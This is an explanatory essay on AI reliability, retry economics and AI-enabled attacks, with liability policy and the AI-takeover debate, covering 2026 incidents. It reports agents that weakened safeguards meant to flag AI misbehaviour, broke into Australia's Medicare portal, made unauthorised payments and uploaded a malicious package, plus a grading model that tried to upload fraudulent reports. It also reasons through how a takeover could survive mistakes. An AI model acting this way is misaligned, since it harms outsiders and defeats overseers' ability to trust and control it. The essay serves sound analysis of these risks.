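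The best-known example is the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down for a fluid under a smooth outside force. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

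OpenAI tried to keep the agents from all failing in the same way by asking some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a breakdown, and by encouraging diverse approaches. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.

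So these were not 10,000 independent attempts, and dividing the cost of one agent by *p* would not give the cost of the proof. People also steered the search, though they could not have read all 2.7 million messages the agents sent one another. Nobody had to catch each agent's mistakes, because a false proof would have failed the final check.

OpenAI put the cost of the search in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents generated about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the share for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million. The prize for solving the problem is $1 million, which would not cover that cost, and OpenAI does not intend to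 claim it.

### How many attempts failed

The cost of a success includes the cost of failed attempts, which developers don't always disclose. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, put the cost of the tokens needed to find its solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took that as the price of each solution, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. If it solved one problem in ten, each solution really cost about $20,000.

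OpenAI was more open about its next release. In October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026), a success rate of about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) put full solutions at 63% of the 372, which lowers the rate to about 6% if only those count. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

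The average result took as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each of the 372 sets of results cost $1,100 to $11,000, including failures. The failures may have cost more, because a model can stop once it finds a proof. But even several times that amount is small compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

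A failure rate of more than 90% therefore mattered little. Sorting the correct results from the incorrect ones mattered more, and was easiest for the 42% of problems that came with a complete proof in Lean. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement is the intended one, but that can take much less work than reading the proof. One paper in the release, on the zeros of a function that govern how prime numbers are spaced, is 199 pages long, while its Lean statement is nine lines.

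Human readers had to check the rest, and they quickly found errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts the same day. Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but the episode shows how errors spread when results build on one another. For instance, the release's proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two of its other new results.

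### AI research and the limits of checking

Companies that develop AI also use it for their own research, where some results are easy to test and others are not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

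| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents also succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the improvement may partly reflect better delegation.

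Success rates like these can save a lot of time when checking is quick. If a researcher needs 15 minutes to check an agent's attempt at a three-hour task, a 46% success rate means an average of 33 minutes of checking per success, and a 25% rate means only an hour. If checking takes an hour and a half, however, the 46% rate means more than three hours of checking per success, and the researcher might as well do the task without the agent. Retrying also helps less than these averages suggest, because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, as they did in METR's repeated runs.

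It can be safer to leave an agent alone with a task it often fails than with one it usually completes. A programmer can run an agent's code on a test machine and discard it if it's faulty. But if an agent monitoring a training run misses a fault, the company may lose days of expensive computing, and someone would have to watch the run too to find out what the agent missed. A 25% success rate may therefore be tolerable for writing code, while 79% is too low for monitoring training runs.

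Failed attempts are not always harmless, either. EconoTimes also mentions an OpenAI report that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A failure that only wastes an hour of computing does little harm, but an agent that disables a safeguard along the way may do damage even if it completes its task.

Checking already takes up much of researchers' attention. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), producing more work than anyone can read closely in a day. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement about research.

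Judgement of that kind is hard to automate because no test suite exists for it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. The researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the preference was clear, and guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models did about as well as guessing.

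Newer models have not clearly improved on this. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, November 2026) reported that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the pairs whose proposals answered different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would work.

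Generating many attempts is much less useful when the judge is weak. Suppose an AI writes 128 proposals, one of which is excellent, and a judge compares them in a seven-round knockout tournament. A judge who picks the better proposal 60% of the time will choose the excellent one with probability 0.6^7, or about 3%. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the chance rises to 16%, compared with 0.8% for random guessing. Real proposals vary more than this, but if nobody can tell which ones are good, generating another thousand mostly gives people more to read.

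Polished writing makes the problem worse. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people later published in the same fields. When experts reviewed samples without knowing who wrote them, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who skims for clarity would accept many weak proposals.

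Research by AI agents works better where a benchmark can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured all ten, so the agents could try a method, see its score and try again. Their best methods significantly reduced the misbehaviour. The agents would have had less feedback if they had been asked to decide which kinds of misbehaviour deserve study.

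### When other people pay for the failures

An attempt can take little effort for the person who makes it because someone else has to check the result. Programmers who maintain free software have had this problem with people who used AI to search for security flaws and sent in whatever it produced. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the effect on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. About a fifth of curl's security reports were AI-generated nonsense, and only about 5% of all reports in 2025, by people or AI, identified a real vulnerability.

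Three or four people each spent half an hour or more on every report, so at a 5% success rate, the maintainers spent at least 30 hours per real flaw. Sending a report took a few minutes and could earn a reward if the flaw was real. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. Better models can find serious flaws, so the share of worthless reports may well have fallen since 2025, but senders still have little reason to check a report as carefully as the maintainers must.

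Spam is an older business of this kind. To measure its success rate for *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that was sending spam, and redirected some of its advertisements to harmless copies of the advertised shops. Over 26 days, the network sent almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy, which led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases. That is one attempted purchase for every 12 million emails, a reliability of about 0.000008%.

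The orders came to $2,732, or about $8 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million at the time, so an advertiser who paid that price would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the network's operators were also selling the drugs, which would let them send the emails for much less. They estimated that the whole network could bring in about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy sales. This business still had a break-even point, but it could tolerate a very high failure rate because an email cost its sender almost nothing, while recipients and their email providers paid for filters and lost time to spam.

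Fraud that involves a conversation takes more work to attempt, because a swindler may write to someone for weeks and get nothing. AI can reduce that work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports a test of personalised emails on volunteers. Emails that AI produced without human help persuaded 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as emails by human experts. Generic emails persuaded 12%. The study had only 101 participants, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over money.

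There is also some evidence from real fraud. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in January 2026 that scams with financial links to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. AI may have made those scams more profitable, or the largest gangs may simply buy the most tools. The payments also don't show whether an AI ran the scam or helped a person write messages. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI helps fraudsters, but much less that it runs whole frauds unsupervised.

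### A largely AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions for each target. The intruders succeeded in a small number of cases.

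Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. A company would switch off an accounting agent that did such work. The intruders could tolerate it more easily, because they could test a password by trying it and lost little more than that time if it was false. Still, Anthropic regarded the fabrications as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since people had to check the results.

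The models in that campaign are more than a year old, and current ones are far more capable. The attackers' failures also had consequences, because Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

### Whether an attacker needs to succeed only once

People who work in computer security often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. This is true when the attacker can keep trying without consequences. Harmful uses of AI can then tolerate frequent failure, and most defences against them need near-perfect reliability. The saying is less true when a failed attempt can reveal the attacker.

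Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure gets the attacker shut out for good with probability *s*. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

*p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*].

For an attacker whose attempts succeed 1% of the time, even a small risk of exposure matters:

| Chance that a failure gets the attacker shut out | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
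| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even a defender who notices only one failed attempt in ten therefore stops this attacker about 91% of the time. An attacker with a 50% success rate would get past the same defender about 91% of the time, so better AI can make attackers less dependent on retrying.

Attackers can also move to another victim. Suppose an intrusion has eight stages, and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each one. The defender only has to notice one stage, so the attacker gets through all eight unnoticed only 17% of the time. But an attacker who tries the same thing on 30 organisations, and doesn't care which of them it works on, has a more than 99% chance of getting into at least one. This assumes that the victims don't warn one another, but in the espionage campaign, one company's discovery exposed the operation against all of them.

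### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, for example, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take over a server. Many people feared a wave of automated attacks on servers whose owners had not yet installed the fixes.

Attackers immediately began trying to exploit PHP2Shell, a bug in PHP. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet worked. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Repeating an attempt millions of times adds little chance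 of success if every attempt fails for the same reason.

The attempts also exposed the attackers. CrowdSec, a security company that shares information about attacks among its customers, reported in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that 1,187 internet addresses had sent such requests in five days. Its network blocked 17 of them before the flaws were public. The number of new addresses held steady at about 130 a day, and by 26 October there was no sign of mass attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* likewise distinguished confirmed attacks from the feared mass attacks.

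Some attackers did succeed. By 28 October, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers, had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes, both that morning and from the same address. These counts don't give a success rate, because only attempts on vulnerable decoys could succeed. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the same day that hackers linked to China had attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls, and breached a network linked to the US government.

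Mass attacks therefore did not appear in the first week, but a smaller, apparently more skilful group did real damage. This fits the idea that the quality of attempts matters more than their number when all the poor ones fail. But a week is short, and it isn't clear how many attackers used AI. Failed attacks also disrupted the defenders. Constantin reported that banks in Japan went offline, although officials there had seen no successful attack.

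### Physical steps and defenders who retry

Retrying is most attractive when an attempt takes seconds and leaves everything as it was. It is less attractive in physical projects with many steps that depend on one another. A project with ten steps, each of which takes a month and works 80% of the time, takes 12.5 months on average if failed steps can be repeated. If any failure spoils the materials and forces a fresh start, the average rises to about three and a half years. At 50% reliability per step, the averages are 20 months and 170 years.

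An AI that can easily retry tasks on a computer can't make a delivery arrive sooner, and each new order for materials gives somebody another chance to notice. It may also be impossible to tell whether step three worked until after step ten. In such projects, reliability at each step matters to a criminal for the same reasons it matters to a legitimate company. AI advice could still make the steps more reliable, with the person who receives it carrying out the physical work.

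Defenders can retry too. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. An AI that finds a real flaw in one attempt out of 100 is as useful to defenders as to attackers, provided that defenders can test its findings automatically and don't overwhelm the maintainers with false reports from the other 99.

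Defenders have a harder task than attackers because they want to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If a program has 20 serious flaws and a search has a 90% chance of finding each, the defenders find all 20 only 12% of the time. A second, equally good and independent search raises this to 82%, and a third to 98%. Each such search cuts the chance of missing a given flaw by a factor of ten, so cheap AI searches could help defenders a great deal if they run them before releasing the program. But if every search overlooks the same flaw, more searches won't help, and an attacker with a different method may find that flaw.

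Finding a flaw doesn't protect a server until someone installs the patch. PHP's developers published theirs within half an hour of the official notices, but across millions of servers, some owners will always install it late. An attacker who will accept any of those servers needs to succeed only once, while one who wants a particular server may find that its owner installed the patch on the first afternoon.

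## Where dangerous autonomy could arrive first

An attacker who will accept any unpatched server can leave an AI running all night, because its failures cost the attacker little and its successes hurt somebody else. A careless company can also run an unreliable AI at other people's risk, without wishing anyone harm. Cases like these suggest an argument about the order in which unsupervised AI will arrive:

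1. People first leave AI unsupervised where failure is cheap for whoever deploys it.
2. A failure that is cheap for the deployer can be very expensive for others.
3. AI may therefore act alone in dangerous ways before people trust it with driving or surgery.

"Dangerous" here means able to seriously harm people other than the user. An AI can cause this harm by making a mistake, such as damaging a stranger's website, or by succeeding at a harmful task, such as stealing a password for a criminal.

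### Where people stop supervising first

Much of what organisations do fits the idea that unsupervised AI starts where failure does little damage. Pan and colleagues found that companies using agents mostly let them take only a few steps between human checks. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that institutions mostly use decades-old statistical techniques and a few hand-picked factors for predictions with serious consequences for people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. The essay gives safety as a major reason.

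AI laboratories, by contrast, run enormous numbers of agents unsupervised during training and testing. If an agent fails a practice task, it gets a low score and the laboratory continues with other runs. In 2026, OpenAI searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). People could have watched only a tiny fraction of those runs as they happened.

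Robotaxis fit less well, because Waymo removed the driver even though a crash can be ruinous. But a safety driver's wages are high enough to justify years of work on removing the driver, so the premise is more accurate if "cheap" means cheap compared with the supervision saved.

Deployers can also misjudge *L*, the loss from an undetected error. A laboratory that believes its test agents can't affect anyone outside will treat their failures as nearly harmless, and will be wrong if the agents can reach the internet.

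### When others bear the loss

In the earlier worked example, a correct result was worth *B* = 100, a person's work cost *r* = 60 and a check cost *k* = 10. Running the AI unsupervised beats having a person check its work when the error rate is below

*k*/(*B* + *L* − *r*).

A deployer who loses 1,000 from each undetected error will accept an error rate of 10/1,040, or about 1%. If the same error costs society 100,000, the acceptable rate is 10/100,040, or about 0.01%. The deployer therefore stops checking at about 99% reliability, although the cost to society justifies checking until reliability reaches about 99.99%.

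The deployer can gain very little by dropping the check. At an error rate of 0.9%, it saves 10 per task but loses 9.36 to extra errors, for a net gain of 0.64. Other people lose an average of 891 per task.

This situation could last about four years if each additional nine of reliability took about two years, as Ord calculated from METR's early data. The AI would need two more nines to go from reliable enough for the deployer to reliable enough for everyone else.

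Most failures that do little harm to whoever deploys the AI also do little harm to anyone else. If an AI draws a bad birthday card, nobody outside the family suffers. To harm strangers, an AI usually needs access to something they own or rely on, such as a website, a bank account or a widely used piece of software. Law and public scrutiny can also make an institution care about losses it doesn't bear directly. A child welfare agency doesn't suffer the harm from a wrong prediction, but it may still be cautious because it has to answer for the result.

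### What the 2026 incidents cost

In several incidents in 2026, AI developers' failures affected outsiders. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a page where OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

The best-documented case began on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything.

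OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The agency noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, about three months after the breach. These dates come from Information Age's summary of almost 100 pages of correspondence that the government released.

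The direct damage seems to have been small, but the response took a lot of work. The agency's security staff had to investigate the portal and strengthen its defences. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, which the prime minister's department ran with five other bodies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

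Other people and organisations bore smaller costs:

| What OpenAI's agents did | Who was affected |
|---|---|
| Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission | An unnamed government website |
| Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet they had not been given | The wallet's owner |
| Requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times, leaving a user's access key in a public log | Vanderbilt University and the user |
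| Reportedly made more than 15,000 edits | The volunteers and readers of a German-language programming wiki |

Forlini describes the first two cases, and Fortune (2026) describes the third. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes the wiki edits and says that OpenAI chose not to disclose them publicly because they resembled incidents it had already shared.

Anthropic had similar incidents. Earlier in the year it searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during evaluations. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The same outside company had built the evaluations in all four cases, and Anthropic notified those affected.

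These incidents are good evidence that losses can fall on people who never agreed to join a test. They are weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because most of the known losses were small. They also don't give a failure rate. Four cases in 481 million transcripts would be about eight nines of reliability, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outsider, and the search may have missed some cases.

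Scale still matters. If one run in 100 million harms an outsider, a laboratory that makes three billion runs should expect about 30 such cases, even though a company that sends 1,000 payments a month would consider each run extremely reliable.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which found 698 incidents related to deception or ignored instructions in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X. Incidents rose 4.9-fold in the six months to March 2026. But users choose what to post, and strange behaviour is more interesting to share than a routine success. More people were also probably using agents by the end of the period, which would raise the number of incidents reported.

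### Making deployers pay

Liability can narrow the gap by making deployers pay for harm to others. In the example, others bear 99,000 of the total loss of 100,000. The deployer's acceptable error rate depends on how much of that 99,000 it expects to pay:

| Share of others' losses the deployer expects to pay | Acceptable error rate | Reliability before it stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96% | 99.04% |
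| 10% | 0.091% | 99.91% |
| 50% | 0.020% | 99.98% |
| 100% | 0.010% | 99.99% |

Even weak liability helps: if deployers expect to pay just 10% of others' losses, that adds about one of the two missing nines of reliability. The share they expect to pay depends on the chance that someone discovers the failure, traces it to the deployer and wins compensation. If only one failure in ten is discovered, and the deployer fully compensates the victims of that one, its expected share is 10%. In theory, a penalty of ten times the harm for each discovered failure would restore the full incentive.

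A small company might not be able to pay the fine. If bankruptcy limits a company's loss to 20,000, the company will accept an error rate of about 0.05%, five times the rate that is best for society, however large the fine is. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged careless companies more, but insurers would need enough data on rare failures to identify them.

Liability also works badly when nobody knows who caused the harm. The owner of the German wiki could see thousands of strange edits without knowing that they came from OpenAI. Reporting rules can therefore be as important as fines. In September 2026, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover OpenAI's incidents. Johnston wanted lawmakers to expand them because voluntary disclosure has limits.

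Australia is moving in that direction. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which usually doesn't require prosecutors to prove that a company intended the harm, only that it failed to take adequate steps against it. This would matter in cases like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI says was unintentional.

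The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The new laws are due to begin in 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how they affect companies' supervision of agents.

OpenAI faced some consequences even without these laws. It apologised, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that work. A company that expects press coverage of a failure already has a larger *L* than one that expects only to discard a failed test. But OpenAI made these changes after outsiders had been affected, and neither such changes nor new laws will do much to restrain an attacker who is anonymous or lives in a country that won't prosecute.

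### Whether danger comes before driving and surgery

At least one careful use of AI, driving, arrived before dangerous autonomy did. Waymo's driverless cars were carrying passengers years before OpenAI's agents carried out any break-ins. But Waymo built a specialised system, chose where it would operate and spent more than a decade improving it. The argument that dangerous autonomy could arrive first applies better to general-purpose agents, which anyone can try on a new task the day they are released.

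Surgery better fits the expected order, in which AI becomes reliable before it acts alone. A hospital that let an AI operate without a surgeon would bear much of the loss if it went wrong, because it would face lawsuits and lose patients. The hospital can also test the AI with a surgeon watching, although that might take years. A fraudster can use an AI without a safe record or the victim's consent.

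The conclusion also depends on how serious a harm must be to count as dangerous. If breaking into a government portal is enough, dangerous autonomy has already arrived. If only a catastrophe counts, being able to fail with little consequence is just one factor. An agent that makes careless mistakes may damage a database, but harm to millions of people usually requires access to something important, a fault shared across many systems, or a plan that works, and carrying out such a plan requires reliability.

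### The case against an AI takeover

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, uses this need for reliability to argue that an AI takeover is unlikely any time soon. Skorburg considers four routes by which AI might take control from people, and finds that each needs long stretches of dependable conduct:

- AI systems make themselves indispensable to officials and pursue an effective strategy despite failures and opposition.
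- An AI runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught.
- AI systems behave well for a long time before they turn on people, and then have robots that can manage without human supplies.
- AI systems compromise every computer on Earth at once.

According to Skorburg, whether an AI could carry through a takeover matters more than how the takeover might start. An AI that can produce a brilliant proof may still lose track of a task when the instructions are incomplete, and a takeover would be full of incomplete information.

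The arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 actions and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An AI that is 99.9% reliable at each action would succeed 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be about 99.99% reliable. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a takeover that would need thousands or even millions of such actions. With a million, the same 90% chance would require about 99.99999% reliability at each.

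People would also try to stop an AI that was attempting to take over the world. The AI could not treat its first attempt as practice, because a failure might lead governments to shut down the systems it depended on. It would also have no other target to try, whereas an attacker looking for an unlocked server can move on to the next one.

The evidence on reliability is discouraging for tasks that must succeed every time. In earlier tests, agents failed unpredictably and did worse on longer tasks. *AI's Reliability Gap* adds a test of whether agents notice missing or contradictory information and ask about it. With complete information, models solved about 75 to 89% of tasks within three attempts. Real-world opponents would withhold as much information as they could, and when the test withheld something the models needed, early results fell to between 4 and 24%, though the best score later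 reached about 29%.

Skorburg thinks AI is improving fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can score each attempt, and much more slowly in politics and organisations, where a takeover would have to succeed. If that is right, today's strongest results are poor evidence that a takeover is near. Developers also respond to unreliability by limiting what agents can do alone, which prevents some mistakes and also removes opportunities for a takeover.

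### Four replies

Some mistakes would not ruin a takeover. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose that only one mistake in 100 exposes the AI. An AI that is 99% reliable would make about ten mistakes but still avoid exposure 90% of the time. If every mistake exposed it, the AI would need to be 99.99% reliable to have the same chance.

The 2026 incidents make this more plausible, because several went unnoticed for months. But those agents were doing brief tasks, not hiding a long campaign, and OpenAI now monitors more of their activity. A government is also more likely to investigate an AI that is gaining power than one that sends too many requests to a university's news page.

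Many copies of a model are more likely to succeed than one, but this advantage shrinks if people respond to failures. If each of 10,000 copies had an independent one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But if they tried one at a time, and each failure had a one in ten chance of leading people to stop all further attempts, the chance that any copy ever succeeded would be only about 1%. Copies of the same model also tend to share weaknesses, and getting them all to act at once, before people could respond, would be another difficult step.

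A third possibility is that reliability will rise quickly. AI that helps to develop better AI could speed up the pace Ord calculated. Skorburg accepts that the gap between ability and reliability will eventually close. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected slower progress, though leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

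*AI's Reliability Gap* gives reasons to expect slower progress in reliability. The effective computing power behind AI grew about 10,000-fold in four years, yet no model came close to one nine (90% reliability) on the realistic tests it describes. Much office work also has no agreed right answer and keeps changing. The essay dates from June 2026, before the latest models. Its author admits great uncertainty, so the essay is a better argument against being confident of an early takeover than against the possibility of one.

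People might also hand over control without any pressure from the AI. A ministry could start by letting an AI summarise its files, then let it recommend decisions, and eventually keep too few experts to question them. The AI would only have to look more useful than the alternative in routine work, which takes far less reliability than a secret campaign to deceive people or defeat an opponent.

This last reply is close to Skorburg's own view. He expects people to rebuild their work around AI to make it reliable, and he thinks the most plausible existential risk is changes that cannot easily be reversed. A company that has dismissed its clerks and redesigned its records for an AI might find it very expensive to go back, even if the AI turns out to make too many mistakes.

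### Decisive and accumulative risk

Skorburg takes the distinction behind this view from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. A *decisive* AI risk would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. An *accumulative* risk would build up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

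Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to climate change, where each emission does little but the total can be disastrous. Disruptions can also worsen one another. For example, an error in one AI's output may spread to other systems that build on it, and a failure in one part of an economy may overload another. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed could push a weakened one over a threshold.

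Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined scenario set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, household devices are used to attack power grids, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with, because people who don't trust the news or the government are less likely to agree on a remedy.

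Skorburg thinks the gap between AI's ability and its reliability protects against decisive risk but contributes to accumulative risk. A decisive takeover requires an AI that succeeds at a long and difficult plan, while accumulative harm can come from AI that succeeds only some of the time. Unreliable agents could even make accumulative harm worse, because they leave more mistakes for other people to repair.

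But repair limits how much damage accumulates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI causes 10 units of damage each year and society repairs half of the damage left from previous years. The total levels off at 20 units. If society repairs only 5% a year, the total rises towards 200. Incidents that are a nuisance in one country could therefore be a serious danger in another, where weaker institutions repair damage more slowly.

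Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but doesn't specify the critical thresholds, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. The incidents of 2026 could be early signs of a society becoming more fragile, or they could lead to better monitoring and stronger laws, as seems to be happening in Australia. So far there is evidence of both damage and repair, but not of which is faster.

### AI research inside the laboratories

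AI research could be among the first places where unsupervised AI becomes very dangerous. Most failed experiments waste only computing time, and by October 2026 agents were already completing nearly half of the shorter research tasks OpenAI gave them. A company that can automate its research could also gain a large advantage over its rivals. But if the resulting model behaves badly, much of the harm could fall on people outside the company.

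A bad idea that lowers a benchmark score is easy to discard, but a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions might pass into the next model. Suppose each model does most of the work of building its successor, and each time there is a 1% chance that a dangerous flaw gets through. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one dangerous flaw gets through is almost 10%. If research speeds up, people also have less time to find such a flaw.

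An AI may also do the checking. Forlini describes one of OpenAI's published cases, from 6 October, in which a model that the company used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Human researchers can still check important results, unless the amount of work grows much faster than the number of researchers.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

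Their most important evidence is a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

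Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Use only the runs of their own forecasting model that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

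The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on METR's figures or on Anthropic's own data. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure were 1.1 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%. METR also called the 80% a guess, and the public report omits the evidence for its claim that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

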